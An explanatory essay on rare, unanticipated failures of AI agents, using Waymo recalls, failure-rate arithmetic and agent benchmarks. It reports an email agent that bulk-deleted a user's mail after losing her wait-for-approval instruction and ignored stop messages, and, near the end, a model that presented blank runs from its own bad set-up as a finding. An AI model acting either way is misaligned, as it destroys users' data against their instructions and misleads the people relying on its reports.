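# Rare and unanticipated failures of AI agents: why they persist, how interaction causes them, and how to test for them

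## What is the long tail, and why does it matter for AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools or acting on its surroundings. Examples include a program that tidies someone's email and a self-driving taxi. Agents handle most of the situations they encounter, but those situations include many that are each rare. Engineers call these rare situations the long tail, and some of the worst agent failures happen in them.

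For example, in February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to sort her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Then Yue pointed the agent at her real inbox, which was much larger. According to her own account, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reposted on his blog, the inbox's size triggered compaction, a step that condenses the earlier part of a session to fit the limited amount of text a model can process at once, and her instruction to wait was lost. The agent began deleting mail in bulk and kept going despite several messages telling it to stop, until Yue ran to the computer and stopped it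 there.

Full inboxes are ordinary things. The trouble was that the trial had not included one.

### The basic terms

Yue's test inbox was a very small evaluation set, the limited collection of tasks or situations used to test a system. Using the agent on her real inbox was deployment, or real use, which usually involves far more situations, and more varied ones, than any test.

The long tail consists of the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of what a system encounters. The name comes from the shape of a graph showing how often each kind of situation occurs, ranked from most to least common. The curve drops steeply, then stays low and flat for a long way. Many situations in the tail contain only familiar things. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a stop sign, a pole and a pedestrian, all of which any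 self-driving car has seen in training. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round.

An edge case is a rare or extreme situation that a design may not cover. Koopman (2026), an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, instead defines it in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* as anything that training covered insufficiently, whether or not people consider it rare. His team once found that a perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, which is common in rain and construction zones, apparently because its training had left out those settings. Under this definition, every mistake a self-driving car makes is an edge case unless the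 equipment is faulty, so the label can no longer explain the mistake. The definition is still a useful reminder that events that are common in the world can be scarce in the data.

Tail risk is the risk from outcomes that are both rare and severe. The long tail includes rare situations regardless of how much harm they do, and most of them are harmless.

### Rarity, severity and anticipation

How often an event happens, how much damage it does and whether anyone foresaw it are separate questions. People tend to confuse them when they talk about edge cases, and Koopman complains that companies use the phrase to dismiss embarrassing incidents, as if rare events were unimportant.

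*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026), a proposal for testing agents, calls for two separate estimates for each class of situation: how often it arises in practice and how much harm a failure in it would do. The paper recommends a mixture of tests, because tests chosen by frequency alone would consist almost entirely of routine work, and those chosen by severity alone almost entirely of disasters. The mixture would draw on deployment logs, incident reports, libraries of adversarial tests and experts' lists of risks. These sources cover only what someone has already met or imagined, so an event that nobody has thought of gets no estimate, and anticipation therefore needs separate treatment.

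An AI agent can respond wrongly to a rare event even when its developers anticipated the event and the agent detects it. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) has built a simulator that generates scenes its cars would almost never encounter, including a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Yet in May 2026, Waymo filed a recall notice with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, over how its cars respond to flooding. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable.

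Designers can also fail to anticipate common events. In August 2024, people living beside a San Francisco parking lot complained that Waymo's empty cars were honking at one another at four in the morning. According to ABC7 Chicago's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024), the cause was software meant to prevent low-speed collisions, which made a car honk when another vehicle backed too close to it. This worked well on city streets, but in a lot full of Waymos manoeuvring around each other, the cars honked repeatedly. The company told CBS News that it "didn't quite anticipate" how often that would happen. The honking cost residents sleep but did no other harm.

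A much graver case complicates the meaning of "unanticipated". In March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. People regularly cross streets this way. Yet the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but then switched between classifying her as "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". At each switch it discarded the record of her movement, so it never predicted her path correctly.

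A claim that nobody anticipated an accident deserves close examination, because often somebody did and the knowledge never reached the design. Uber's test cars had driven the route of the crash about 50,000 times, and their human operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block. The operators' training covered jaywalkers, but the software made no proper provision for them. Uber relied on the operator to handle such cases, and she was looking at her phone. The NTSB judged this to be the probable cause of the crash, and it also faulted Uber's assessment of risk.

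### The arithmetic of scale

Even a well-foreseen failure can stay out of sight in testing if it is rare enough. Suppose a failure has probability p of occurring in any one run. A single run avoids it with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each run, the chance that it appears at least once in 10,000 test runs is 1 − (0.999999)^10,000, or about 1%. If people run the same agent ten million times a day after release, the expected number of failures is 10,000,000 × 0.000001, or ten a day.

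*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a similar example for a chat model. If one prompt in a hundred million makes the model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred. Koopman, who likens a severe car crash to a lottery win in reverse, makes the same point with the American Powerball lottery. Its grand prize goes to about one ticket in 292 million, so someone who studied the results of a million tickets would very probably conclude that no such prize exists.

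These calculations cover a single failure, but a long tail contains many. Suppose an agent has a thousand different faults, each of which appears in one run in a million. Together they cause about one run in a thousand to fail. A test of 10,000 runs would produce about ten failures, nearly all of different kinds, and about 990 of the faults would not appear at all. The testers could estimate roughly how often the agent fails, but they would know very little about what most of its failures look like.

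The formula rests on two assumptions that real life often breaks. One is that runs are independent. In deployment a shared cause can push many copies of an agent into trouble at the same moment, as a blackout in San Francisco did to Waymo's cars. The other assumption is that the test draws on the same mixture of situations as deployment. Yue's small inbox presumably never grew large enough to trigger compaction, so within that test the probability of this failure was close to zero, and further weeks of trial would have shown nothing. More runs help only with failures that the test is able to produce. (How low a failure rate one can infer from a clean test is a separate statistical question.)

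### Why agents are more exposed

All of this applies to any software that many people use, including a chatbot that only answers questions. The problem is worse for agents for several reasons, the most obvious being that they take many steps. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer whom Goldman interviewed, says that a system with 95% accuracy on individual steps "becomes chaotic" over a 20-step workflow. By the formula above, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The 95% is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, though agents can often notice and fix their mistakes. Higher accuracy helps a great deal if the number of steps stays the same. At 99.9% per step, an agent gets through 20 steps without error 98% of the time. But people give better agents longer jobs, and over 1,000 steps the figure falls back to 37%.

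An agent's actions also change the world. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes the common type of agent as a large language model inside a "scaffold", software that feeds the model information and turns its output into commands. If a chatbot wrongly recommends deleting an email, a person still has to act on the advice, but the same model in a scaffold with access to the mail account can delete the email itself. Each action also changes what the agent encounters next, so an early mistake can lead it into a situation that no tester would have thought to set up.

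The setting also matters, and designers mostly do not choose it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast two ways a model might learn that its developer is about to replace it. In a typical questionnaire, the model reads a few tidy sentences that state the relevant facts and ask what it would do. At work, an agent would receive a jumble of lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office gossip and a cheerful email about an upgrade, and would have to work out that the email was about its own replacement. They are more interested in dangerous behaviour than in accidents, and they concede that there is only preliminary evidence that models act differently from how they say they would. Even without that evidence, a question written for a test clearly leaves out most of the clutter an agent would face at work, and this difference matters just as much for ordinary mistakes.

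Finally, people and other agents respond to what an agent does. They give it new instructions, trust it too much, misread its questions or get in its way, and the agent has to respond in turn.

Unlike a system that gives one answer, however, an agent can look around, try again and ask for help. This flexibility reduces the number of situations that end in failure. One consultant told Goldman about an agent that arranged a dry-cleaning pickup by email, watched the doorbell camera to confirm it and reported back. But flexibility helps only when the agent can tell that something is wrong, and Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in exactly the situations it was not trained for.

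### Three sources of surprise

Surprises can come from the environment, the task, or interaction with people or other agents. Environmental surprises are conditions in the world that the agent's training or design did not properly cover, such as a flooded lane or a person crossing mid-block.

A task can differ from those an agent was tested on even when the setting is familiar. Yue gave much the same instruction for both inboxes, but the second job was larger. Other tasks are vaguer or longer than the tested ones, or depend on a fact that nobody wrote down.

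People and other agents are also part of the environment, loosely speaking, but unlike flood water they adjust to what the agent does, which makes their behaviour hard to script in advance. Koopman recounts how, in January 2026, a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, asked a remote assistant, a company employee who helps its cars with hard cases, whether a vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, wrongly answered no. Asking for help was a sensible precaution, but the answer led the car to drive past a stopped bus with its red lights on.

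One incident can involve more than one source. The size of Yue's inbox was a surprise in the task, while her inability to stop the agent by messaging it from her phone was a failure of interaction. Identifying the sources is still useful because each calls for a different kind of test. Engineers can simulate a flooded road, but to test how an agent handles real tasks, they need real tasks or good copies of them. Testing a single car would not have revealed the honking in San Francisco, because a car honked only when another backed towards it.

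## Why do new rare situations keep appearing after earlier ones are fixed?

Robotaxis have the longest public record of rare failures of any AI agent. Bystanders can film them, US rules require their operators to report crashes, and a company that finds a safety defect must describe it in a recall filing to NHTSA. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least five recalls, over stopped school buses, flooded roads, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes and police officers directing traffic. These recalls are formal notices of a defect. The cars don't have to visit a garage, because Waymo owns the fleet and can update its software or restrict where it drives.

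Waymo usually acted within weeks, but its cars kept passing school buses, and by October they were again driving where freeway lanes were closed. Poor repairs could explain some of this, but Koopman's older explanation would hold even if every repair worked perfectly.

### Two worlds with the same failure rate

Koopman argued in a 2018 position paper that what he calls the "drive/fail/fix" process may never make autonomous vehicles acceptably safe if surprises have a heavy tail, another name for the long tail. In this process, developers drive a vehicle until something goes wrong, fix the cause, and drive on. He summarised the argument in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) on his blog, Safe Autonomy.

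Two imaginary worlds show why. In the first, a car faces 100 hazards, each occurring on average once per 1,000 hours of driving. In the second, it faces 100,000 hazards, each occurring on average once per million hours. Multiplying the number of hazards by the rate of each gives 0.1 events an hour in both worlds. Someone who counted only failures would see one every ten hours in either world and could not tell them apart.

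Suppose that engineers permanently fix each hazard when it first appears. If a hazard occurs at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance that it has not yet appeared after t hours is e^(−rt). After 10,000 hours, this chance is about 0.00005 (e^(−10)) for a hazard in the first world and about 0.99 (e^(−0.01)) for one in the second.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hazards | 100 | 100,000 |
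| Average time between occurrences of each | 1,000 hours | 1,000,000 hours |
| Events per hour at the start | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hazards fixed after 10,000 hours | practically all 100 | about 995 |
| Events per hour afterwards | below 0.00001 | about 0.099 |

The engineers in the second world have made almost ten times as many repairs but have removed about 1% of the risk. A long list of fixed bugs is therefore weak evidence of progress unless we also know how many are left.

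Koopman (2018) presented a version of this argument, measured in miles, in slides for a NASA workshop. He compared two hypothetical worlds that both start with a million miles between surprises and are tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the testers meet each about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, they meet only about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

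One objection is that a large fleet drives enough hours to get through the whole list of hazards. That could work if every hazard were about equally rare, as in the second world. Half the risk would then be gone after about 693,000 hours, which 4,000 cars driving ten hours a day would cover in 17 days.

Real hazards presumably occur at all frequencies, including very rare ones. In a simple model, they fall into groups, where each group has ten times as many hazards as the one before and each hazard in it is ten times rarer. Every group then adds the same amount to the total rate of hazards, and each tenfold increase in driving lets developers find and fix roughly one more group. Progress never stops in this model, but each equal reduction in the rate takes ten times as much driving as the last. If the first reduction takes the fleet from 10,000 hours of driving to 100,000, the second ends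 at a million hours and the third at ten million.

Nobody has measured whether the rare situations that robotaxis meet have a heavy-tailed distribution. Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. The best reason to suspect a heavy tail is that ordinary things can combine in so many ways. A hundred familiar features of a street, taken three at a time, give 161,700 combinations. Most need no special treatment, but some do, and local custom adds more. Koopman's examples include students racing across a busy road from their bus just before a class starts, and chairs that people put out to reserve parking spaces.

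### How likely is the next failure to be a new one?

An engineer with a log of failures can get some idea of how much remains unseen. Alan Turing devised the method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a kind never seen before is

N₁ / N

where N is the number of events in the log and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once. If a log holds 200 failures, and 60 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next failure will be new is about 60/200, or 30%.

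Suppose we remove one event from the log at random and treat it as the "next" event. It is new relative to the rest of the log only if no other event is of the same kind. This is true for N₁ of the N events.

Suppose engineers in each of the two worlds log failures for 10,000 hours without fixing anything. Each log will hold about 1,000 events. In the first world, each hazard appears about ten times and almost none appears just once, so the estimate is close to zero. In the second, about 990 events are the only one of their kind, so the estimate is 99%. The ratio distinguishes the two worlds even though their total failure rates are the same.

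This method is harder to apply to a real fleet, partly because engineers fix hazards. If they repair each hazard the first time it appears, each kind is logged only once, and the estimate is 100% in both worlds. The method requires a log from one unchanged version of the system, or a way to tell which later situations would have made the old version fail.

The estimate also assumes that events are independent. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Recording these as seven entries of one kind, instead of one entry for the day, would make the log look more repetitive and new situations seem less likely.

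The estimate also depends on how events are sorted into kinds. A month before the Bay Area events, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs that marked freeway ramps as closed. The two sets of events are the same kind if both are labeled "construction zone", but different kinds if they are labeled "missed a ramp sign" and "drove between cones". Broader labels make N₁ smaller and lower the estimate, even though the cars will meet the same situations. Whatever the labels, the ratio measures only novelty, not how much harm the next new failure will do.

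### The San Francisco blackout

Both imaginary worlds have a fixed list of hazards, but a fleet can create new hazards by growing. On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out along major roads. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers learn to do. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

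Sometimes, though, a car would ask a remote assistant to confirm its choice before it went. Waymo had set up these checks out of caution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time many cars sent requests at once, which created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the existing congestion. Police were directing traffic, and the city advised people to stay at home. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

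A sensible check can do this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and enough staff to answer 600 requests an hour. On a normal day each car asks for help once in ten hours, so the staff get 100 requests an hour and answer them almost at once. If a small outage causes 100 of the cars to ask twice an hour, the total rises to 290 requests an hour, which the staff can still handle comfortably.

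A larger outage could reach all 1,000 cars. If they all kept moving, they would send 2,000 requests an hour, more than three times what the staff can answer. But a waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once only 300 cars are moving, because those cars send 600 requests an hour, which the staff can handle. The other 700 stand still for about 70 minutes each. The software in each car is no worse than it was the day before. Tests of a single car would have shown a cautious vehicle that got a quick answer, and even the small outage would have given no warning of what a large one would do.

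The cars' problems were linked, partly because all the cars relied on the same pool of people to resolve uncertain situations. The earlier arithmetic assumed the problems were independent. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noted that some robotaxis in images from the day were also blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

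Smith wrote before Waymo had explained what happened, and he labelled several of his ideas as speculation. He suggested that the outage might have cut wireless communications, that the cars might have rejected every course the assistants proposed, or that Waymo might have lacked a good way to sort and assign requests when they exceeded its capacity. Poor management of the queue could make delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo later confirmed that there was a backlog, but its account doesn't show how well the company managed it.

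Stopping a car is often safe for its passengers. But Koopman and Widen (2024) pointed out that a car that immobilises itself to avoid a crash can raise the risk for other people, for instance by delaying an emergency vehicle. They argued that the usual safety terminology was not designed with this kind of harm in mind.

Others had foreseen the staffing problem too. Smith and a co-author, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency plans that covered overwhelmed remote assistants. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee had recommended planning for transport emergencies in general. Smith called the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable".

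Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with dark signals more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests to remote assistants by removing some human checks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the assistants had been correcting the cars. The fix is also specific to dark signals. Koopman argues that companies need enough remote staff for any event that confuses many cars at once, and should plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before they experience one.

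### Did the repairs hold?

The two-worlds example assumes that each repair lasts and that it creates no new hazard. Waymo's school-bus recall is a problem for both assumptions.

Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo produced a software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and by mid-September it had deployed the release broadly. According to Waymo's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could now treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

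Waymo first recorded such an event on 22 September, and its engineers traced the fault in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated every affected car to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of the way. This was a very fast repair by car industry standards. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Almost a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update. Schools documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

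We can conclude from these figures that the update did not end the violations, but not how much it helped. The faulty release was on the road for about two months before the repair was complete, and the period after the repair lasted nearly a year, so most incidents could fall after the repair even if the rate had dropped a lot. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it and pursues it.

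Later violations may also have had different causes. A change to the car's priorities would not prevent a remote assistant's wrong answer, such as the one that sent a car past a bus in Austin in January 2026. Koopman raises another possibility, that retraining sometimes fails. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained system handles everything from camera images to driving decisions. Engineers may struggle to find the training data that would remove a faulty behavior from such a system.

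Freeway construction zones make up a longer series. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries by Waymo cars:

- On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones that the authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's awareness of closures.
- On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June it decided on a recall.

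Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The fix improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated the whole driverless fleet by 29 June.

Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites new recall documents that list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. A department spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, that the new incidents came after the restrictions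 and corrective actions that followed the 18 May incidents. The order also cited a car that seemed to try to get past Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country and on 19 November filed two recalls, one of them over closed freeway lanes. Rivers puts the recalls at 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributed the closed-lane events to "unusual circumstances", reported no collisions or injuries, and was still working on a remedy. The department described the same pattern as "recurring incursions". The June repair clearly did not bring the rate near zero, but an outsider cannot work out whether it lowered the rate without the number of freeway miles before and after June.

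The second recall arose from a collision. A Waymo had followed a police officer's directions at a junction, and then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Officers directing traffic and obstructions are both ordinary, but the cars handled the two badly when they coincided at the wrong moment. The company finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

The last example is the May recall over flooding, which followed an event on 20 April involving one empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. In its filing to NHTSA, Waymo called this an interim remedy and said a final one was in development. Such a restriction relies on somebody predicting where the water will be, rather than on the car handling water better.

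On 18 November heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the approaching storm and had already reduced its fleet, but one car blocked traffic at a flooded city junction and another became disabled at a second one, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a register of robot incidents that draws on press reports. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. The precautions probably kept many other cars out of the water. But the April restriction applied to faster roads, and these failures happened at city junctions.

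In both the school-bus and construction filings, Waymo described a conflict between two reasonable aims. The vehicle had to stay stopped for the bus without obstructing it, and to keep out of the construction zone while avoiding other hazards. Engineers have to rank each new rule against all the existing ones, and they can get the order right in every case they have considered but wrong in one they have not. A repair can therefore add new possible failures, as the August 2025 update did.

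### Safer on average

Despite these failures, the published evidence suggests that robotaxis are safer than human drivers. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers (Kusano et al., 2025) compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks for the same cities. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer with suspected serious injuries, though the serious-injury figure is less certain because it is based on few crashes. The pedestrian figure agrees with a statement by Waymo's safety chief, in Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, that its cars have twelve times fewer such crashes than human drivers. More recently, Waymo has claimed 95% fewer serious crashes of all kinds.

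The authors work for the company, which is a reason for outsiders to repeat the analysis. But the differences are large enough that a modest error in the human benchmark would not remove them.

A robotaxi fleet can cause fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still fail in ways that baffle people. Suppose that over some distance human drivers cause 100 injury crashes, 95 through familiar faults such as drunk driving, speeding and inattention, and five through odd misreadings of a scene. Over the same distance, the fleet causes five familiar crashes and 15 odd ones. It has 80% fewer injury crashes overall but three times as many odd ones. People will notice the odd crashes because a human driver would seldom have made those mistakes, but they can't see the 90 familiar crashes that didn't happen.

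The heavy-tail argument is compatible with all this, because it is about how quickly repairs lower a failure rate, and a rate that falls slowly may already be low. If human drivers in the two imaginary worlds had 0.5 events an hour, the car would be five times safer than they were in both worlds from the first day. A company in the second world would then have a good case for deploying its cars, but little basis for promising that the surprises would soon stop.

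Critics reply that an average does not settle whether a fleet is acceptable. A commenter quoted in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, compares robotaxis with a new cancer drug, whose manufacturer cannot excuse deaths in a trial by saying that people die of cancer anyway. The comparison is a fair argument for oversight but a weaker one for keeping the cars off the road, because regulators approve drugs with serious side effects when patients do better with them than without. Koopman takes a middle position in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, treating a net reduction in harm as the starting point for judging safety.

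Injury rates also leave out much of what went wrong in Waymo's year, including cars that passed school buses or drove among cones without hitting anyone, and cars that stood in the road during the blackout. Some of these events were harmless. Others may have avoided injury only by luck, and as a fleet grows, events like those will eventually injure someone.

An average also describes past driving, with particular software on particular roads. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Most updates presumably leave most behaviour unchanged, but the one in August 2025 gave a fleet with an excellent record a new fault within weeks. Changes of territory matter as much. Kusano and colleagues used data from before February 2025 and compared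 driving on surface streets only. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, so the results do not cover the roads on which its cars later drove into construction zones.

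## Why do agents that do well on tests still fail at real work?

Much of the work that people would like to give AI agents is harder to define than a robotaxi's job, and high test scores there have often not led to useful results. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running on the model GPT-5.5, completes 82% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a popular set of about 100 jobs done by typing commands. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) gave the same agent and model a set of projects that professionals had already completed at work, and it fully completed 24% of them.

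One possible explanation is that real work is hard to define, so tests made of well-defined tasks leave out much of the difficulty. Another is that average scores don't show how erratic an agent is. A third is that agents often lack the necessary skill, and a good deal of the evidence supports this.

### What a test task leaves out

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. Whoever adds a task to one has to describe it fully enough for a stranger to attempt and decide in advance how to grade the answer. These requirements exclude some realistic requests, even from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues that uses more real work than most. Its organisers reject a request such as "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nobody could check the result objectively. They accept a request to reproduce a particular game in the program RPGMaker XP, because software can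 compare the maps, characters and events with the original, but a client would be much more likely to send the first request.

Real requests also have unstated requirements. A manager who asks for last quarter's sales may not mention that refunds should be subtracted from the total, because everyone in the office knows it. Someone has to like the result too, and two reasonable clients can disagree about whether the same logo is finished.

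Jobs also have a long tail of tasks that each come up rarely. Suppose an office worker does 20 kinds of task every week and another 200 kinds once a year each. In a 50-week year, that makes 1,000 common tasks and 200 rare ones. An agent that handles all the common tasks and half the rare ones succeeds about 92% of the time, but it still fails about twice a week, each time at a different kind of task, and somebody has to catch the failure. The same agent would score 100% on a benchmark that sampled only the weekly tasks. Even a small shop, like the one an agent ran in Anthropic's Project Vend, gets many unusual requests.

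### Agents' Last Exam

Sun and colleagues tried to cover more of this variety. They grouped the kinds of work that people do mainly on computers into 55 fields, and found that 16 earlier benchmarks together missed 13 of these fields. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already finished, many of which had taken days or weeks. The collection now has 1,490 tasks. The organisers have made 150 public and keep the rest private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

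Each task comes with a description, input files and the software to use. The agent works on a remote computer for up to five hours and saves its results in a folder. A program then compares them with the expert's reference answer. The program usually starts by checking a condition that any usable answer must meet, such as that a cutting tool's path doesn't collide with anything. An answer that fails this check scores zero, however good the rest is. Before a task is admitted, a panel of experts confirms that the reference answer is right, that the grading is neither too strict nor too lax, and that the description gives enough context.

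The version of October 2026 reports these shares of tasks fully completed, for some of the combinations of agent software and model:

| Agent software and model | Easiest tier | Broad tier | Hardest tier | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0% | 24.0% |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0% | 22.0% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 35.8% | 18.2% | 0% | 21.1% |
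| Grok CLI, Grok 4.3 | 9.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 6.6% |

The hardest tier has 38 tasks. Four combinations succeeded on one of them (2.6%), and the others succeeded on none. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what the best agents can do now.

Codex scores higher when partial credit is counted. It fully completed 38% of the tasks on the easiest tier but earned an average score of 65%, and on the hardest tier it completed none but averaged 11%. Much of the shortfall is therefore work that is partly right, which may save an expert some time but still needs an expert.

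Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of Anthropic's Claude Code running the model Opus 4.7. In about three quarters of them, the agent misunderstood the task or chose an unsound approach, and Sun and colleagues conclude that it mainly lacked knowledge of the field. Agents without that knowledge tended to improvise a script where a professional would have used a specialised program.

A "failure to understand the task" can result from unstated requirements or from a lack of skill. A practical way to separate the two is to ask whether a competent person could do the task from the same instructions. For example, a description that doesn't name the program to use for a 3D model is enough for an architect but not for an outsider. The expert panel judged that the descriptions were sufficient, which suggests that most of these failures were failures of skill. The test is imperfect because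 the experts who did the original projects also knew their clients and their trade.

### The same instructions, given to people

*Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison more directly with GauntletBench, a set of 100 tasks. There are 20 tasks in each of five professional applications that earlier tests had mostly neglected: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. The tasks require an agent to follow events over time, read diagrams and reason about three-dimensional objects. The best agent completed 19.1% of them, while people with no expertise in the applications completed over 80%.

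If non-experts can do most of the tasks, the instructions can't be missing very much. The agents lacked fairly specific skills, since the benchmark's designers chose to test abilities they thought other tests had overlooked. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well agents do office work in general. It also dates from June 2026, and agents have become better at operating computers since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, another test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

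Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested agents on its own work. For its October 2026 round, it chose 11 tasks of the kinds its staff do regularly, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each of six models received a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the work against a list of things it would expect from a person. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the items on average.

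Epoch published results for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that those two leading models are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on it. The two models' 17-point gap at real work is therefore good evidence that benchmarks miss something. Some of the gap may be luck, because a test of this kind has few tasks and, in October at least, each model tried each task only once.

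A model can meet 82% of the requirements and still pass no task, because passing a task means meeting all of its requirements. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the agent has an independent 82% chance of meeting each. It would meet all ten only 14% of the time (0.82^10). Real requirements are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows how hard it is to produce work that nobody has to fix.

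The details of the failures are more informative than the scores. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. It set the limit on their output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who sees a fifth of the results come back empty should suspect the set-up without being told to.

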